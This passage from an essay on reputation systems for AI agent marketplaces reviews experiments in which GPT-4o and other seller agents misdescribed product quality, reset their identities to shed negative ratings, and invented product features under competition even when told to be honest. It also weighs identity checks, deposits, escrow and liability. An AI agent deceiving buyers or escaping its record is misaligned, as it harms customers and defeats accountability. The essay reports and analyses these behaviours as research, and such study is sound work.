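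Experiments have begun to test what AI sellers do when they can change identity. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs of a simulated market, each with ten sellers and ten buyers trading for ten rounds. All of them used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A high-quality product cost the seller $4 and sold for $8, and a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller who advertised a low-quality product as high-quality could earn $6, compared with $4 for an honest sale of a high-quality one. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. From a set round onward, sellers could re-enter the market with a clean record.

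Sellers reset in an average of 10.6 out of 100 decisions per run. When Lei and colleagues asked them separately whether they would reset, they chose to in 63.4 percent of cases. But in asking, the researchers told every seller that it had collected many negative reviews through fraud, whether or not it had, and that a reset would clear them all. The lower figure is better evidence because it counts actual resets.

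However, these resets could not have earned the sellers anything. The marketplace fixed all prices, and buyers had more money than they could spend, so every listed product sold regardless of its seller's rating. L in the re-entry condition was therefore zero. A seller could take only one action per round, so resetting apparently also lost it a round of sales. Lei and colleagues had told the sellers that a higher rating might attract more buyers, and the sellers seem to have acted on that. The experiment shows that AI sellers will sometimes drop a record when they have the option, but it can't show how they respond to the actual gains and losses from doing so.

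The sellers were also more honest than profit alone would explain. Ratings didn't affect sales, so a seller that cared only about money would have misdescribed everything it sold. In the main comparison, sellers misdescribed 13 percent of the products they sold (45.8 of 357 per run), though another count in the same paper puts misdescribed listings at 26 percent. The agents often passed up an easy gain, like the people in Wibral's final round who still gave buyers a good return.

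Lei and colleagues also tested a form of escrow. A seller could back its claim with a deposit, $8 for a high-quality claim, and lost the deposit if a buyer challenged the claim and the claim was false. Misdescribed sales fell to 14.0 per run, or 3 percent. The size of this effect is uncertain, because small changes to the market greatly affected the results. In other runs, where sellers could exchange messages and read news of higher fees, a price war or urgent debts, there were only 7 to 10 misdescribed sales per run even without escrow. During the price war, escrow made little difference (8.0 against 9.8).

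### Disciplining the operator or the agent

A human seller who runs her own shop both decides whether to cheat and loses income after a complaint. With an AI agent, the agent writes the listing or does the job, but the operator loses the income. A bad rating gives the operator a reason to rewrite the agent's instructions, supervise it more closely or replace its model, but also a reason to open a new account. The agent may never see the rating, and may not act differently if it does.

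In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI merchants write product listings in competition with rivals and measured how often the merchants invented features such as "fully waterproof". Even when the merchants were instructed to be honest, their fabrication rates under competition were 63 to 80 percent, depending on the model.

Yang and colleagues then designed a rating system for a marketplace that cannot check such claims and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. The system ignores complaints up to roughly the rate that an honest seller would receive by accident, which they set at about 7.5 percent. Complaints above that rate lower the seller's rating, and high ratings fall by more than low ones because buyers are less likely to question a trusted seller. A seller with a lower rating then sells less.

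This protected buyers even when a merchant kept lying, because fewer people bought from it. To change what the merchants wrote, Yang and colleagues had to add a short note to a merchant's instructions after each fall in its rating. The note reminded the merchant to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them. With the note, merchants invented far fewer features. Explaining the rating rule in advance did not lead them to correct themselves in the same way.

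On a real marketplace, the operator would normally have to add that note. Operators have good reason to add it if they want to keep the account, but not if they profit from the lies and can easily replace the account. The merchants in Yang and colleagues' experiment could not open new accounts, so we don't know whether they would have chosen to do that over making their listings more honest.

An economic model in which the seller maximises income therefore describes the operator better than the agent. An agent that is trying above all to complete its task might cheat a customer even when this costs its operator money. It might also stay honest when cheating would pay, as most of Lei and colleagues' sellers did. Ratings can still remove a bad agent from the market if its operator loses enough business to decide to switch the agent off, but this may not happen if nobody is watching the income.

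### Tying records to a verified operator

People who think reputation can still work want records to attach to whoever runs the agent. Xiong and colleagues recommend that registers limit how much each person or firm, rather than each address, can influence the ratings. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, was joining a project to show who is behind an agent. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a draft system that ties an agent to an internet domain name. This would help buyers confirm that they are dealing with the agent at a particular address, but an operator can buy another domain for a few dollars. To prevent re-entry, a system has to recognise the same operator under a second name, as Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier would.

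The main objection is that operators can get around the checks by using new companies and rented identities, as human sellers do. It can also be unclear who the operator is. If a platform runs agents for ten thousand customers, they would all suffer for one customer's fraud if the record were attached to the platform, but keeping a separate record for each customer would require ten thousand identity checks.

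Permanent identifiers also carry risks for honest users. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks how identifying agents would affect the people they act for. An agent that shops, travels and books medical appointments under one name could leave a detailed trail of its user's life. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to single out particular agents and their users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it was too early in November 2025 to tell whether any of these schemes would work at scale.

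### Limits and deposits for newcomers

Another approach is to let new identities remain easy to create but limit the damage each one can do. A marketplace could cap the size of a new agent's orders or hold back its payments for a while. A cap on each account does little against an operator with ten accounts, who can take ten times as much. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes capping the total that a group of accounts can take. Each honest agent decides how much money it is willing to risk on the agents it knows, and these amounts limit how much can flow through those agents to strangers. An operator can create a thousand new identities connected through one trusted contact, but together they can take no more than honest agents have risked on that part of the network.

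Honest newcomers bear much of the burden. Under such a system, an unknown new operator would get little business, however good its agent is. Friedman and Resnick found the same waste in dues.

Deposits can earn a newcomer trust right away, but they may have to be very large. In the earlier 95 percent example, where a better reputation made theft more attractive, suppose locking up a dollar costs the operator one cent per month. By Gatta and colleagues' formula, the deposit would have to exceed 75 percent of the money the agent handles before a better reputation made theft less attractive. The deposit also makes honest work less profitable. If locking up money costs more per month than the rate at which the operator discounts future income, a larger deposit makes a good reputation more tempting to exploit. Small operators may be unable to raise the money, and someone has to decide when an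 agent has forfeited its deposit.

### Escrow, direct checks and liability

People who consider ratings too weak would rather make each transaction safe by itself. ERC-8183, a standard that Gatta and colleagues describe, lets a customer place the payment in escrow until an evaluator decides whether the agent has done the job. An agent's record then matters much less, and so does its ability to escape that record. Lei and colleagues' results offer some support for this approach, although their simulation always had access to a product's true quality and settled every challenge correctly.

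Real evaluators make mistakes, and a dishonest operator may try to bribe or impersonate them. Some results are easy to check, such as whether a file arrived or a program runs. But as Yang and colleagues point out, a marketplace often has no way to verify what a seller claims about a product. A buyer may not discover that an agent's legal advice was wrong until months after the escrow has paid out.

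Legal liability can reach further back, because a customer who discovers the harm later can still sue. It also makes the operator pay, and the operator can change or switch off the agent regardless of the agent's own goals. But the customer first has to find the operator, which takes much the same identification as a lasting reputation does, and the operator has to have money or insurance. Liability also suits large losses better than small ones, because few customers would go to court over a 70-cent job, even if the same operator had cheated a hundred thousand others.
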